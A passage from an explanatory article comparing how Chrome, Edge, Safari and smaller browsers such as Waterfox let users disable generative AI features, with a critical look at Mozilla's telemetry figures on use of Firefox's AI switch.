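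Neither of these experimental settings is a lasting choice, since Google can rename or remove them at any time. Users also have to turn off the AI Mode button on the new tab page separately. Firefox users were in a similar position with about:config before the browser added AI controls.

### Gemini Nano, the model on the computer

Chrome also has an on-device model, Gemini Nano. It takes up about 4 GB, more than six times the combined size of the models for Firefox's launch features. Chrome can use it to help with writing, summarise pages, organise tabs and warn about scams.

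Websites can use the model too, and that affects when Chrome downloads it. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes the process as follows:

1. A website's code asks for one of Chrome's AI functions, such as the one that summarises text.
2. Chrome runs a short test to estimate how fast the computer's graphics processor is.
3. Depending on the result, Chrome picks a version of the model with about 4 billion parameters or one with about 2 billion. Some computers without a suitable graphics processor can run the model on the main processor. If the computer is too weak for that, Chrome downloads nothing.
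4. The download continues in the background, even if the user closes the tab that started it.

Chrome can start the download when a website only checks whether the model is available, as can happen on a new user profile with scam detection turned on. Firefox instead downloads a model after the user chooses to use a feature that needs it.

In spring 2026, many people found an unexplained multi-gigabyte file called weights.bin on their computers. heise online's *Commotion about unsolicited AI file downloads in Chrome* traced the downloads to the triggers described in Google's documentation. Google later raised the free disk space it asks for to about 20 GB, but the company confirmed to Android Authority that the model still takes about 4 GB.

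Chrome already had an off switch for the model by then. Google says it began rolling out the switch in February, the month of Firefox 148, according to Android Authority's instructions for removing the file. The switch, called "On-device AI", is under Settings, System. It is on by default, according to Brink's *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome*, and turning it off deletes the model. Google says Chrome won't download or update the model after that. This is the closest Google comes to Mozilla's promise that choices will stay in place.

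Using the switch is safer than only deleting the folder. Chrome automatically deletes the model when disk space runs low, but a website can then trigger a new download. The same would probably happen if a user deleted the files by hand.

A Google spokesperson said in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* that the model powers scam detection and tools for developers "without sending your data to the cloud". This is a good argument for on-device models, and Mozilla makes it too. But the On-device AI switch removes the AI that keeps data on the computer and leaves Gemini and AI Mode, which send data to Google. People concerned about privacy have more reason to turn those two off.

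People who turn off AI in Chrome may also lose some protection. Google's *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* says that Chrome's Enhanced Protection uses Gemini Nano to identify fake technical support pages. Google could let people keep scam warnings while blocking the other AI features.

### Chrome's policy for all generative AI

Google has a setting similar to Firefox's switch, but it is designed for administrators. The GenAiDefaultSettings policy sets a default for Chrome's generative AI features, and administrators can make exceptions for individual features. As of August 2026, Google listed twelve features that the policy covers on Windows, Mac and Linux, including Gemini, AI Mode, writing help, tab organising and AI-made themes.

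This list includes AI history search and Google Lens, while Firefox's switch leaves the equivalents of both running. The list doesn't mention page translation, which Mozilla blocks, or Gemini Nano, which has its own policy.

If nobody sets the policy, Google allows the features. For consumers, the default also lets Google use data from Chrome's own AI features to improve its models. Schools on Google Workspace and companies that manage Chrome through Google's cloud get the features, but Google doesn't use their data this way.

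Chromium (2024), the open-source project behind Chrome, shows how the browser applies the policy. The code goes through a list of AI policies, skips any that the administrator has set individually, and gives the general value to the rest. As in Firefox, a new feature is covered only if developers add it to the list. But Chrome writes the value to each feature's own preference whenever it applies the policy, so a feature added to the list later should be blocked without anyone repeating the setup, whereas Firefox's switch runs its block routines only when the user confirms it.

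The same file uses "kill switch" in almost the opposite sense, for an internal setting that stops Chrome from applying the policy's default.

This policy may not work on home computers. Pureinfotech's *How to permanently disable all Google Chrome AI features via Registry* says people can turn off "virtually every AI feature" by adding Google's enterprise policies to the Windows registry. But in *Requesting ability to disable GenAI features that google is rolling out*, a user of Brave, a browser built from Chromium, reported that an update had made the browser ignore GenAiDefaultSettings because the policy was "not set by a cloud source". Companies can set policies from the cloud with Google's management console, which most households don't have.

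If the setting has no effect in Chrome, a likely explanation is the behavior one user reported in Brave, which takes its policy code from Chromium. That report doesn't prove Chrome does the same. Typing chrome://policy into the address bar shows which policies Chrome has accepted. If it has rejected the general policy, the policies for single features may still work.

The policy for Gemini Nano, GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, is easier to use. Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* explains that setting it to 1 in the registry blocks new downloads and removes existing models, without a restart. The US Defense Department's security guide for Chrome requires that value. In the edition on STIG Viewer (2025), a computer fails the check if the policy is missing.

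### Turning off AI in Chrome at home

Without the registry, a home user can get fairly close to Firefox's switch in four steps:

1. Open Settings, choose AI innovations and then Gemini in Chrome, and turn off everything on the page.
2. Turn off writing help at chrome://settings/ai/helpMeWrite and AI history search at chrome://settings/ai/historySearch.
3. Open Settings again, choose System and turn off On-device AI.
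4. Open chrome://flags, set the two AI Mode entries to Disabled and restart Chrome.

The addresses in the second step come from *Stop the slop by disabling AI features in Chrome*, which reports that history search was already off and warns that using it sends Google information about the user's browsing. Firefox's semantic history search, by contrast, starts without asking the user but keeps everything on the computer.

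These steps leave the AI Mode button on the new tab page, along with smaller features such as AI-generated themes. Google's AI summaries still appear in search results, as they do in Firefox. Google will also decide whether any new feature it adds is on by default.

### Copilot and its browsing mode in Edge

Microsoft used to offer a simpler choice. In July 2025 it introduced Copilot Mode, an optional setting in Edge that let the Copilot assistant take over the new tab page and act on websites. Microsoft promised in *Meet Copilot Mode in Edge* (2025) that people could "switch back to classic anytime with a simple toggle".

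Windows Report's *Microsoft Edge Is Giving Users an Easy Way to Turn Copilot Mode Off* found that after a user switched back from Copilot Mode, a test version of Edge could show a message on a new tab inviting them to turn Edge into "your AI browser powered by GPT-5". The message had a "Not now" button. Mozilla had ruled out such reminders for anyone who turns on Firefox's AI-blocking switch.

On 13 May 2026 Microsoft retired Copilot Mode and built its features into Edge (*New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile*, 2026). Copilot can now compare the user's open tabs, draw on their browsing history and refer to past chats. Microsoft says Copilot does this with the user's permission, and that people can choose the features they want in Edge's settings "or leave off the ones you don't". It presented the change as making Edge simpler to customise.

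That may be true for people who want some of the features. For those who want none, Microsoft replaced one toggle with many settings, but the old toggle never covered everything. Pureinfotech's *How to disable every AI feature on Microsoft Edge for Windows 11*, written while Copilot Mode still existed, treats the Copilot chatbot and writing help as separate from that mode. According to the guide, people could turn all of these off in Edge's ordinary settings, which is more than Chrome offers.

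Since the retirement, people who had kept Copilot Mode off to avoid its features also have to check each feature separately. Nobody reset their earlier choice, but it no longer avoids them all.

Microsoft's plans for Edge make a Firefox-style switch less likely. When Mozilla announced its AI controls, Windows Central asked whether Microsoft would ever do the same, and noted that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wanted Edge to become a "true agentic browser", meaning one in which AI can use the same tools as the user. Suleyman wanted to change Edge rather than create a new product, which gives Microsoft little reason to maintain a version of Edge without AI.

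### Edge's new switch for on-device AI

In October 2026, Microsoft began testing a switch in Edge that sounds like Firefox's but does much less. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, reported that the Canary edition had a switch for on-device AI, but that it was unclear exactly what it turned off.

Five days later, Brink (2026) published instructions for Edge 158 and later in *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge*. The switch is on the "Copilot and AI" settings page and is off by default, so Edge starts without on-device AI, unlike Chrome. Microsoft warns that some features might not work with the switch off.

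The switch's name suggests that it doesn't affect Copilot, which runs on Microsoft's servers. If so, it has the same weakness as Google's switch, because a user can turn off the model that keeps text on the computer and still have an assistant that sends text to a server.

Microsoft also builds Edge from Chromium, so administrators can block Edge's local models with a policy that has the same name and values as Chrome's. According to Microsoft's documentation, users can't override this policy. Administrators need a different policy to show or hide the Copilot button in Edge for Business, which Microsoft (2025) added to its roadmap that June.

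Microsoft has also given in to complaints about single features. In June 2026 it removed Edge's AI history search after a backlash, according to *Microsoft just pulled the plug on Edge’s creepy AI history search* (Okemwa, 2026). That month it also released an extension that hides Copilot's answers in Bing, its search engine. Jordi Ribas, who leads search at Microsoft, explained that "Not everyone wants AI for everything" (Okemwa, 2026, *Microsoft finally realizes not everyone wants Copilot AI in Bing Search*). The press called this extension a "kill switch" too, but it covers only search results, which Firefox's switch doesn't affect.

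### Turning off AI in Edge at home

An Edge user who wants as little AI as possible can do the following:

1. Open Settings and choose Copilot and AI. Turn off the Copilot features there, and check that On-device AI is off. Older versions call this page "AI innovations".
2. Hide the Copilot button in the toolbar, which Thurrott's *Microsoft Edge Now Lets You Hide its Copilot Button* says has been possible since version 144.
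3. Turn off the writing assistant's hint, a blue dot beside the cursor. It has a setting of its own, described in *Enable or Disable Writing Assistance Blue Dot Hint on Blinking Cursor* in November 2026. Microsoft offers the assistant only in the United States.
4. Install Microsoft's extension to hide AI answers in Bing.

Copilot remains part of Edge after these steps, even with its button hidden. The steps also don't cover future features. Microsoft's May update added quizzes, podcasts made from open tabs and a study mode, so an Edge user would have to repeat the first step after major updates.

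### Safari and Apple Intelligence

Apple makes the operating system as well as the browser, and Safari's page summaries rely on Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features and models built into Apple's recent devices. The off switch is therefore in the device's settings, not in Safari.

In macOS Tahoe, which Apple released in September 2025, Mac users can turn off Apple Intelligence in System Settings, under Apple Intelligence & Siri. iPhones have a page with the same name in Settings. Home users can do this themselves, and it takes fewer steps than turning off AI in Chrome or Edge.

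Apple's switch affects much more than Safari. It also turns off Apple's writing tools and Mail summaries, so someone who objects only to AI in Safari would have to give those up too. Firefox's switch has a similar but smaller problem, because blocking AI also removes ordinary link previews.

Turning off Apple Intelligence can free about 7 GB on a Mac, according to *How to Prevent Chrome Browser from Downloading 4GB of Local AI Model* (Cuevas, 2026). This doesn't remove Chrome's Gemini Nano, so a Mac owner who uses both Safari and Chrome needs to turn off Apple Intelligence and Gemini Nano separately.

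Apple's setting doesn't always stop Firefox's Shake to Summarize, because on older iPhones the feature doesn't depend on Apple Intelligence. Anyone who wants to be sure can also block it in Firefox.

With Apple Intelligence off, Safari still displays AI answers in search results and AI features on websites, as every browser does.

### The four browsers compared

The table describes the desktop versions. Where Google and Microsoft have different arrangements for administrators, it says so.

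| Question | Firefox | Chrome | Edge | Safari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there one switch? | Yes | No, but administrators have one policy for twelve features | No | Yes, but for the whole device |
| Does it cover later features? | Yes, if Mozilla registers them | Only through the policy, if Google adds them to its list | No | Probably, if they rely on Apple Intelligence |
| Does it delete downloaded models? | Yes | Yes, with the On-device AI switch | Yes, with the policy; unclear for the switch | It frees about 7 GB on a Mac |
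| What is the default? | Most features visible but not running | Gemini visible but needs an opt-in; on-device AI on | Copilot visible; on-device AI off | Depends on the device's Apple Intelligence setting |
| Does the choice survive updates? | Mozilla promises that it will | On-device AI should stay off; experimental settings may disappear | No general promise; Microsoft retired the Copilot Mode toggle | Unclear |
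| Can a home user do it? | Yes | Mostly, in several places; the general policy may not work at home | Yes, one feature at a time | Yes |

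## What do smaller browsers offer people who want no AI?

People who don't trust Mozilla's switch can use a browser whose developers leave out generative AI. Waterfox, LibreWolf, Tor Browser, Pale Moon and Vivaldi do this in some form. Brave, DuckDuckGo and Opera include AI tools that users can hide or turn off, so people who move to them from Firefox mostly still rely on settings to avoid AI.

| Browser | Code it depends on | Generative AI |
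|---|---|---|
| Waterfox | Firefox ESR | No LLMs by default; keeps translation |
| LibreWolf | Firefox | Developers say they won't support it |
| Tor Browser | Firefox ESR | Developers remove or hide Mozilla's features |
| Pale Moon | Its own engine, which split from Firefox's years ago | Has none of Mozilla's AI features |
| Vivaldi | Chromium | No chatbot, summaries or form filling by LLMs |
| Brave | Chromium | An assistant, Leo, which users can hide |
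| DuckDuckGo | The operating system's web engine | Chat and search answers, which users can turn off |
| Opera | Chromium | An assistant, which users can turn off |

By mid-December 2025, LibreWolf's developers had said on Mastodon that they hadn't supported generative AI and wouldn't. They said any such feature in LibreWolf had "slipped through" from Firefox, and that they would remove or disable it once they knew about it. Perplexity search and link previews had got in this way. LibreWolf users may therefore still come across an AI feature for a while, but they can report it as a mistake.

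Pale Moon's developers have less to remove because they stopped following Firefox's main code long before Mozilla added these features. In a forum thread titled *Firefox going AI, to the surprise of nobody*, Pale Moon's founder, Moonchild, complained that Mozilla had added AI without asking whether users were interested and was now promoting a way to block it. This complaint does not commit Pale Moon to staying free of AI.

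Vivaldi won't use LLMs to summarise pages, chat or fill in forms until they meet strict standards of accuracy, transparency and safety, according to CyberInsider's *Vivaldi rejects AI integration, commits to human-centric browsing*. Its co-founder, Jon von Tetzchner, argued in August 2025 that AI browsing makes people passive and takes readers away from publishers. Hoffman, in *Vivaldi's co-founder pledges to keep AI out of the browser*, later quoted him as telling people who find AI useful to use it, adding, "But we're not going to force it on you." That statement alone would also allow an optional assistant, which is what Mozilla says it offers.

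### Where Waterfox draws the line

Waterfox has the most detailed policy of these browsers. Its developer, Alex Kontos, published "No AI* Here" on the day Enzor-DeMeo announced the "modern AI browser". The asterisk matters because Kontos ruled out LLMs, "Full stop", but defended Firefox's translation models as useful tools with a narrow purpose.

Kontos's argument starts from an old technical name for a browser, "user agent", meaning a program that acts for its user. Kontos argued that an LLM that reorganises the tabs or decides what someone sees is a second agent between the user and the browser, and that the user can't inspect its reasoning. Mozilla's promise of an off switch didn't satisfy Kontos, because people who leave the AI on still can't tell what it is doing. This is a reasonable worry about Smart Window, but it doesn't apply to somebody who has blocked every AI feature.

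Kontos at first called translation models auditable and LLMs black boxes, a weak contrast because both are neural networks whose inner workings are hard to explain. In a correction the next day, Kontos put more weight on what a model does and what data it can access. A translation model returns text that a user can compare with the original, whereas an assistant may have broad access to someone's browsing. Kontos trusts the translation model more "regardless of whether they're both neural networks under the hood".

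By January the policy had become more flexible. Waterfox's *LLM Usage Memorandum* (2026) says the browser doesn't include LLMs "by default", but users may install AI extensions or turn disabled AI features back on. It rules out AI agents that mediate browsing and any mandatory LLM feature. It also lists the machine learning features Waterfox keeps: translation, speech tools, address bar ranking and automatic alt text for PDFs.

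Alt text is an awkward case for this policy. Half of Firefox's alt text model is DistilGPT-2, a small language model, so Waterfox accepts a language model if it is small and does one job. It is also unclear whether the feature works in Waterfox, because Waterfox turned off the engine that runs it a month before publishing the memorandum.

In the memorandum, an interviewer also told Kontos that Mozilla had trained its translation models on copyrighted text taken from the web, and asked whether this changed Kontos's view of them. Kontos replied that "AI-free" wasn't quite the right description of Waterfox and that users could choose their own AI tools, which doesn't answer the question. Someone who objects to how companies make AI models would have the same objection to translation in Waterfox as in Firefox.

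### Why Waterfox won't ban all AI

Some users took Waterfox's promise to mean no AI of any kind. They asked Kontos to drop code changes that involved AI, apparently including changes inherited from Mozilla. In *Where Waterfox stands on AI and LLMs*, Kontos (2026) replied on 18 September that this was impossible because people had used LLMs in some way on every major browser engine.

Security fixes are the best evidence for this. Kontos cited more than 423 Firefox security bugs that LLMs found and people then patched, as well as 21 previously unknown flaws in ffmpeg, a widely used video program. A fork that rejected those fixes would leave its users open to attacks that no longer worked on Firefox. Kontos called this "cutting off your nose to spite your face". The developers of the Linux kernel and of curl, a data transfer tool, also work with AI, so a ban would have to extend well beyond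 the browser.

Kontos had taken a similar view in February, when Youssuff Quips (2026) asked about AI-written code. Kontos agreed with another developer who didn't mind people using AI this way.

The second half of the September post is less persuasive. Kontos listed everyday uses of AI, such as spam filters, autocorrect, face unlock and traffic prediction, and told people who reject AI "in all its forms" that they already rely on it. This argument works against people who mean that literally, but most of the Firefox protesters objected to generative AI, and a person can accept a spam filter while refusing a chatbot. Kontos also called a blanket rejection of AI "ableist", because translation and image descriptions help disabled people. That is a good reason to offer those tools, though it doesn't show that everyone should want them.

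Kontos still opposed LLMs in the browser, and wrote that this position would "likely never change". Kontos mainly objects to sending browsing data to other companies, but thinks even a model on the user's own computer can carry privacy risks. In the same post, Kontos condemned the environmental damage and ethical problems of LLM development, and said that AI music and art often amount to theft.

### The warning about Mistral

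The September post followed an argument over Smart Window. Within two days of the announcement that Smart Window would add Mistral's model, Kontos posted a warning on Bluesky about the partnership's privacy policy. He ended it by calling LLMs useful tools that "need boundaries", and the word "useful" angered some Waterfox users. The September post links to the warning but doesn't explain which terms were the problem.

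Mozilla doesn't appear to have replied. The closest thing to an answer is a joint statement that Mistral had already published with Mozilla on 16 September. According to the statement, Mozilla's servers don't save conversations by default, and partners like Mistral "agree to zero data retention". In its Smart Window privacy notice, Mozilla says that it doesn't train models on people's use of the assistant and never keeps chat logs without permission.

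These terms are fairly strict, but a critic could still question parts of them. Mozilla may run temporary experiments in Smart Window that process additional browsing data, although it promises to announce any material change. For creating memories, the notice cites both consent and "legitimate interest", a legal ground in European privacy law that doesn't require a company to ask first. Users also can't check whether Mistral deletes what it receives. Kontos's basic objection applies regardless of these details, because the assistant has to send text from the user's browsing to a server to work.

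### How developers keep Mozilla's AI out

A fork's developers regularly bring Mozilla's new code into their own browser to get security fixes and support for new web standards. That code also includes AI features, so the developers have to find each one and either delete its code or change the preferences that turn it on.

The Tor Project removes Firefox's AI features carefully because its browser is for people who need to stay anonymous. It removed the chatbot sidebar and link previews in test version 15.0a4, according to Neowin's *Tor Browser says no to Firefox's AI features as it removes them*. Mozilla then created the AI controls, which Tor's developers also had to examine. In the Tor Project's *Review Mozilla 2005800*, a developer noted that the new browser.ai.control preferences might help hide AI settings, but wondered how they would work alongside the machine learning preferences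 Tor already managed.

The Tor Project had already removed Firefox's AI features from its browser, but it still had to deal with Mozilla's settings for them. In March, it reviewed the AI settings outside the AI controls page and considered two ways to hide them. It could change Mozilla's function canShowAiFeature to always return "false", or it could use browser.ai.control.default. If it changed the function, it would have to maintain that change and check it whenever Mozilla edited that part of Firefox.

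Waterfox shows what happens when developers miss something. Waterfox's *6.6.6* (2025), a set of release notes from 9 December, admitted that pop-ups introducing AI link previews could appear even though the feature itself was off. Waterfox had disabled Mozilla's system for remote experiments, but link previews used separate code. Old settings imported from a Firefox profile could also have brought the feature back. Waterfox responded with these changes:

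- It set browser.ml.enable to false, so any feature that tried to start the general AI engine would fail.
- It turned off link previews and locked the preference.
- It locked two more preferences, one for the user's opt-in to key points and one for having joined the experiment.
- It kept browser.ml.chat.enabled at false, which hides the built-in chatbot.

Waterfox went further than Firefox's switch, which leaves browser.ml.enable unchanged. Translation still worked because it has its own engine. But most of the code was still in the browser, and determined users could override the locks.

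Waterfox 6.7 moved from Firefox ESR 140 to ESR 153. Waterfox's *6.7.0-beta.1* describes this as a year of Mozilla's work in one release. The new code included the chatbot sidebar and its shortcuts, which Waterfox turned off by default. Developers of a fork based on the ESR deal with new AI features less often, but then have many to check at once.

Later Waterfox releases did more for people who want the AI code gone. According to Waterfox's *Changelog*, version 6.7.4 stopped including the ONNX runtime, one of the engines that run AI models. It also added a "Disable AI in search results" setting, which is on by default. Firefox's switch doesn't affect AI in search results.

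People who want to stay with Firefox can also add Betterfox (2026), a ready-made file of preferences. The project had more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by February. Its edition for Firefox 148 sets browser.ai.control.default to "blocked", but in Firefox's April code, that preference alone didn't hide the launch features. Betterfox points people who manage several computers to a longer list of preferences, but for a single computer Firefox's own switch is more reliable.

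### What people give up by switching

Security is the most important concern with smaller browsers, and Waterfox's record is mixed. Mozilla's fixes often appear in its public code before the official release, so a fork such as Waterfox can sometimes publish them first. Waterfox 6.6.16 included every fix then available for Firefox ESR 140.13, ahead of Mozilla's schedule. But version 6.6.14 contained only most of the fixes in another Mozilla security advisory, and users had to wait for 6.6.15 for the rest. The changelog doesn't date each release, so readers can't use it to work out how long Waterfox usually takes to release fixes.

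Some of Waterfox's privacy decisions also reduced protection. In version 6.6, it stopped updating the browser's lists of revoked security certificates and dangerous add-ons between releases. If a website's certificate was stolen, the browser might have kept accepting it until the next version. Waterfox restored those updates in 6.7, but in the same version it fully disabled Safe Browsing, a Google service that warns people about known phishing and malware sites. This prevents any contact with Google but removes warnings that many people rely on. Someone who moves to Waterfox only to avoid AI would probably not expect to lose them.

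Another risk is that Kontos runs Waterfox alone. Kontos ended the September post by turning off notifications for the weekend after "countless hours" of work, which is reasonable but leaves nobody obvious to respond if an urgent flaw appears over a weekend. Version 6.7 also removed many appearance settings, and Waterfox restored more than 120 of them in 6.7.1.

Kontos argues that Waterfox is more accountable than many other forks because it has a legal entity and formal policies. Some projects have neither, so their users have no recourse if the developers break a promise. Kontos also credits this structure for Waterfox's access to Widevine, the copy protection that many streaming services require. The argument is fair, though Kontos competes with those forks. A company can also change its policies, as Firefox users fear Mozilla will.

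Waterfox needs money from search too. In its March post *15 years of forking*, Waterfox explained that its ad blocker would leave text ads visible on the default search partner's page to keep the project going. Startpage, the partner at the time, later asked to be removed, and Waterfox temporarily switched to 1.org before choosing Qwant for 26 regions. It now asks supporters to allow ads on Qwant and sells an ad-free search subscription. Mozilla's dependence on Google is much larger, but leaving Firefox doesn't take users away from browsers funded by search companies.

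Users of these forks still depend on Mozilla. Waterfox, LibreWolf and Tor Browser all need it to keep developing Firefox's engine, and Kontos couldn't replace that work alone. If so many people left Firefox that Mozilla weakened, the forks would suffer too. Vivaldi, Brave and Opera don't rely on Mozilla because they use Chromium, but Google decides how that engine develops. Pale Moon is the most independent, but its small team has to keep an older engine working with modern websites.

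### Did people leave Firefox?

Some people switched browsers, or said they would. In a thread on the FreeBSD operating system's forum, *Firefox to go full AI with new CEO*, one user described the announcement as the last straw after nearly 28 years with Firefox and its predecessor. Another had tried Waterfox and found importing data worked well. They disliked the idea of putting AI throughout a browser, adding "a knob to disable it" and expecting users to trust the knob.

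There seem to be no reliable download or user figures on how many people did the same after December 2025. Hoffman put Vivaldi at roughly 4 million users, about a fiftieth of Firefox's 200 million, but that total doesn't show how many came from Firefox or why.

Market share figures can't settle the question either. A browser identifies itself to websites with a short piece of text, and LibreWolf and Tor Browser send the same text as Firefox, partly so that their users don't stand out. A firm that counts visits by reading that text would record someone who switched from Firefox to LibreWolf as still using Firefox.

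## How many people used the switch, and what does that show?

Enzor-DeMeo wrote in his essay of 25 August 2026 that "almost nobody used" the switch. He reported that about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely in the months after it came out, and 3% turned off specific features. He said people were more likely to turn off features close to generative AI than translation, but gave no numbers for individual features.

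He had given CNET the same two percentages in June, according to The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*. The August figures may therefore be the June ones repeated, in which case they cover less than four months. In the CNET interview, he also said the switch was already "on the roadmap" before the protest, which fits the forum posts from November.

Enzor-DeMeo concluded that having a way out is "the most important thing", even if few people take it. He also warned against reading the low figures as a sign that people love AI.

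### What Firefox records about the switch

Firefox sends Mozilla telemetry, meaning data about how people use the browser, unless they turn it off. In Firefox 149, telemetry about the AI controls page consisted of four measurements, according to Debian's *metrics.yaml*, the Linux distribution Debian's copy of a Mozilla file:

- whether the switch is on
- whether each feature is blocked
- an event when somebody moves the switch, with its new position
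- an event when somebody changes a feature's menu, with the feature and the new choice

Mozilla could have calculated the 1% from the position of the switch or from the events, and the two methods can give different answers. Somebody who turned the switch on in March and off again in April has used it, but would not appear in a count of switches that were on in June. Enzor-DeMeo didn't say which method Mozilla used.

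The 3% may leave out some people who blocked features soon after the launch. Firefox 148 could report when somebody moved the switch, but not when they changed one of the menus below it. sopsal asked for the missing measurements in Mozilla's *Add granular telemetry for AI Controls preference changes* (2026), and Mozilla added them in version 149, four weeks after the launch. If the 3% comes from menu events, it excludes people who blocked a feature in those four weeks and never changed that menu again. A count of blocked features would include them, because Firefox still stores their choice in its preferences.

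Telemetry probably also misses many people who got rid of AI before the switch existed. In Mozilla's tests, the measurements depend only on the new preferences that begin with browser.ai.control, so if somebody turned off translation in about:config years ago, Firefox would apparently report it as not blocked. Users who worked through Windows Report's list of nine preferences in 2025 to avoid AI may look like people who don't mind it in these figures.

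A count of blocked browsers could also overstate how many people chose to block AI. If an administrator blocks AI on a thousand computers, the count could rise by a thousand, even though none of their users made that choice.

None of the four measurements covers people who started to turn on the switch and gave up. In Mozilla's April code, clicking cancel in the confirmation dialog closes it without recording an event. So these measurements can't show whether Signez's "scare screen" deterred anyone.

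### How many people is 1%?

Firefox has about 200 million monthly users, so the arithmetic is simple:

1% × 200 million = 2 million

3% × 200 million = 6 million

"About 1%" could be from 0.5% to 1.5%, or 1 to 3 million. The 200 million is a count of "clients", according to Mozilla's *This Week in Data* (2026). A client is roughly one copy of Firefox, so someone who uses it on a laptop and a phone may be counted twice.

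Two million is small for Firefox but large by most other standards. It is half of Vivaldi's user base, by Hoffman's estimate. In the same June article, The Next Web reported that Firefox's free built-in VPN had reached 1.5 million sign-ups and about 800,000 active users. The VPN had been out for only a month, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they are similar in size, and describing one as "only 1%" and the other as "1.5 million signups" makes them seem very different.

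Nobody outside Mozilla knows which users the 1% is a percentage of. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the figure covers both mobile and desktop. But AI controls reached phones only on 19 May, less than four weeks before the CNET interview was in the news, and ESR users didn't get them until July. If Mozilla divided by all its users, it included many who had little or no chance to use the switch. If 30% of the 200 million were in that position, the same 2 million people would be 1.4% of the remaining 140 million.

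It is also unclear whether the 1% and the 3% overlap. Turning on the switch marks every feature as blocked, so if Mozilla counted everyone with at least one blocked feature, the 3% already includes the 1%. If it counted changes to the menus, the groups are mostly separate, because moving the switch isn't recorded as a menu change. The Next Web and PiunikaWeb both wrote "another" 3%, which suggests separate groups. Separate groups would total 4%, or about 8 million, rather than 3%, or 6 million.

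### People who turned telemetry off

Someone who distrusts Mozilla enough to block AI may well have turned off telemetry too, and Mozilla can't see what those users do with the switch. It can still count many of them as users because Firefox sends a separate, very limited message for counting active users, which has its own setting, according to Mozilla's *Manage daily usage ping data collection settings in Firefox*. Multiplying 1% by 200 million therefore assumes that people who turned telemetry off use the switch at the same rate as everyone else.

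The effect of that assumption is easy to work out. If t is the share of users who send no telemetry, and r is the share of those users who turned on the switch, then:

true share = (1 − t) × 1% + t × r

If 10% of users send no telemetry (t) and 30% of them turned on the switch (r), the true share is 0.9% + 3% = 3.9%, almost four times the published figure. The 10% and 30% are invented for illustration. Even if all of the users without telemetry turned on the switch, the total would be only 10.9%. For a majority of Firefox users to have blocked AI, nearly half would have to have telemetry off.

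Outsiders may be able to check the 1% figure. Anyone can look up low-resolution totals of Firefox telemetry on GLAM, a public Mozilla site (Mansfeld and Inden, 2026, *A Browser's Perspective*). If GLAM includes the measurement browser.global_ai_control_is_blocking, the totals could show whether use of the switch grew after June. No one seems to have published such a check, and like the 1% figure, it would miss people whose Firefox doesn't send telemetry.

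### Why did so few people use it?

Commentators mostly took the figures to mean that few people objected to AI. PiunikaWeb called the numbers "tiny" and the loudest critics a minority. The Next Web concluded that people wanted the option of a kill switch but did not want to use it, and suggested that most of those who had asked for one either didn't follow through or found some features worth keeping.

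PiunikaWeb is probably right that only a minority of Firefox users feel strongly enough to block all AI. The Next Web's conclusion doesn't follow from the figures, because nobody knows how many people asked for a switch. Even if everyone who complained in Huang's thread had turned on the switch on the first day, they would be fewer than one in 2,000 of the people who used it.

Leaving the settings alone doesn't turn most of the features on, although The Next Web also wrote that the remaining users "left everything on". To know whether these users like AI in Firefox, one would need the number who opted in to each feature. Firefox records some of this, including menu changes to Enabled, but Enzor-DeMeo didn't give those numbers.

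The low use has at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Many people may not mind the features. The best evidence is that two or three times as many people blocked single features as blocked everything. These people had found the page and were willing to change settings, yet most of them left some AI available. But some may only have wanted to remove one annoying button and not thought about the rest.

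Many others may never have heard of the switch. It is on a settings page that people have to look for, and Mozilla was still introducing it to readers of its blog in September. Some people may have known about it but never got round to using it, as the research on defaults would suggest. The strongest objectors may have left Firefox before February or turned off telemetry.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see if it is true |
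|---|---|
| Most users don't mind AI in Firefox | When Firefox asks people to choose, with neither answer preselected, most keep AI available |
| Most never learned of the switch | A neutral message about the switch raises its use well above 1% |
| People keep the default | The message changes little, but many people block AI when they have to answer a question |
| The objectors left or had telemetry off | A survey that finds people outside Firefox turns up many former users who left over AI, or current users with the switch on and telemetry off |

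Mozilla could test the first three explanations with one experiment. It would divide users at random into three groups, show one group nothing, show another a message about the switch, and require the third to answer a question about AI. With 100,000 people in each group, even a rise in use of the switch from 1% to 1.2% would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The experiment couldn't measure people with telemetry off, so testing the fourth explanation would require a survey.

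Without such a test, low awareness and inertia are the safest explanations for much of the gap, because they affect almost any setting people have to look for. They would keep use low whether most people liked AI, hated it or had no opinion.

### What Americans think of AI

Enzor-DeMeo supported his warning about the 1% with a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Americans and AI 2026* on 17 June. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, finishing the day before Firefox 148 came out. The participants belong to its American Trends Panel, a standing group that answers its surveys, and Pew presents the results as representative of all US adults. The margin of error for a sample of this size is at least 1.4 percentage points.

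The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reported that 49% of adults used chatbots and 44% used ChatGPT, by far the most popular one. Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) noted that most people who didn't use chatbots were 50 or older.

Despite those usage figures, only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one. Nearly two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. 67% didn't trust the government to regulate AI, compared with the 59% who lacked confidence in companies. Gottfried and colleagues found that even younger adults' views leaned negative.

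If Firefox users had the same opinions as American adults, 40 in every 100 would expect AI to harm society, and one in 100 would have turned on the switch. At most one in 40 of those who expect harm would have used it. So Enzor-DeMeo is right that leaving the switch off is poor evidence that a user likes AI.

But the survey doesn't show a large hidden demand for the switch either. Pew asked about society, companies and government, and people can worry about all three without minding a translation button. About half of adults don't use chatbots, but they don't need a switch for that because they can just not open one. Firefox's users also live all over the world and chose a browser that few other people use, so their opinions may differ from those of Americans in general.

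### Did Firefox lose users in 2026?

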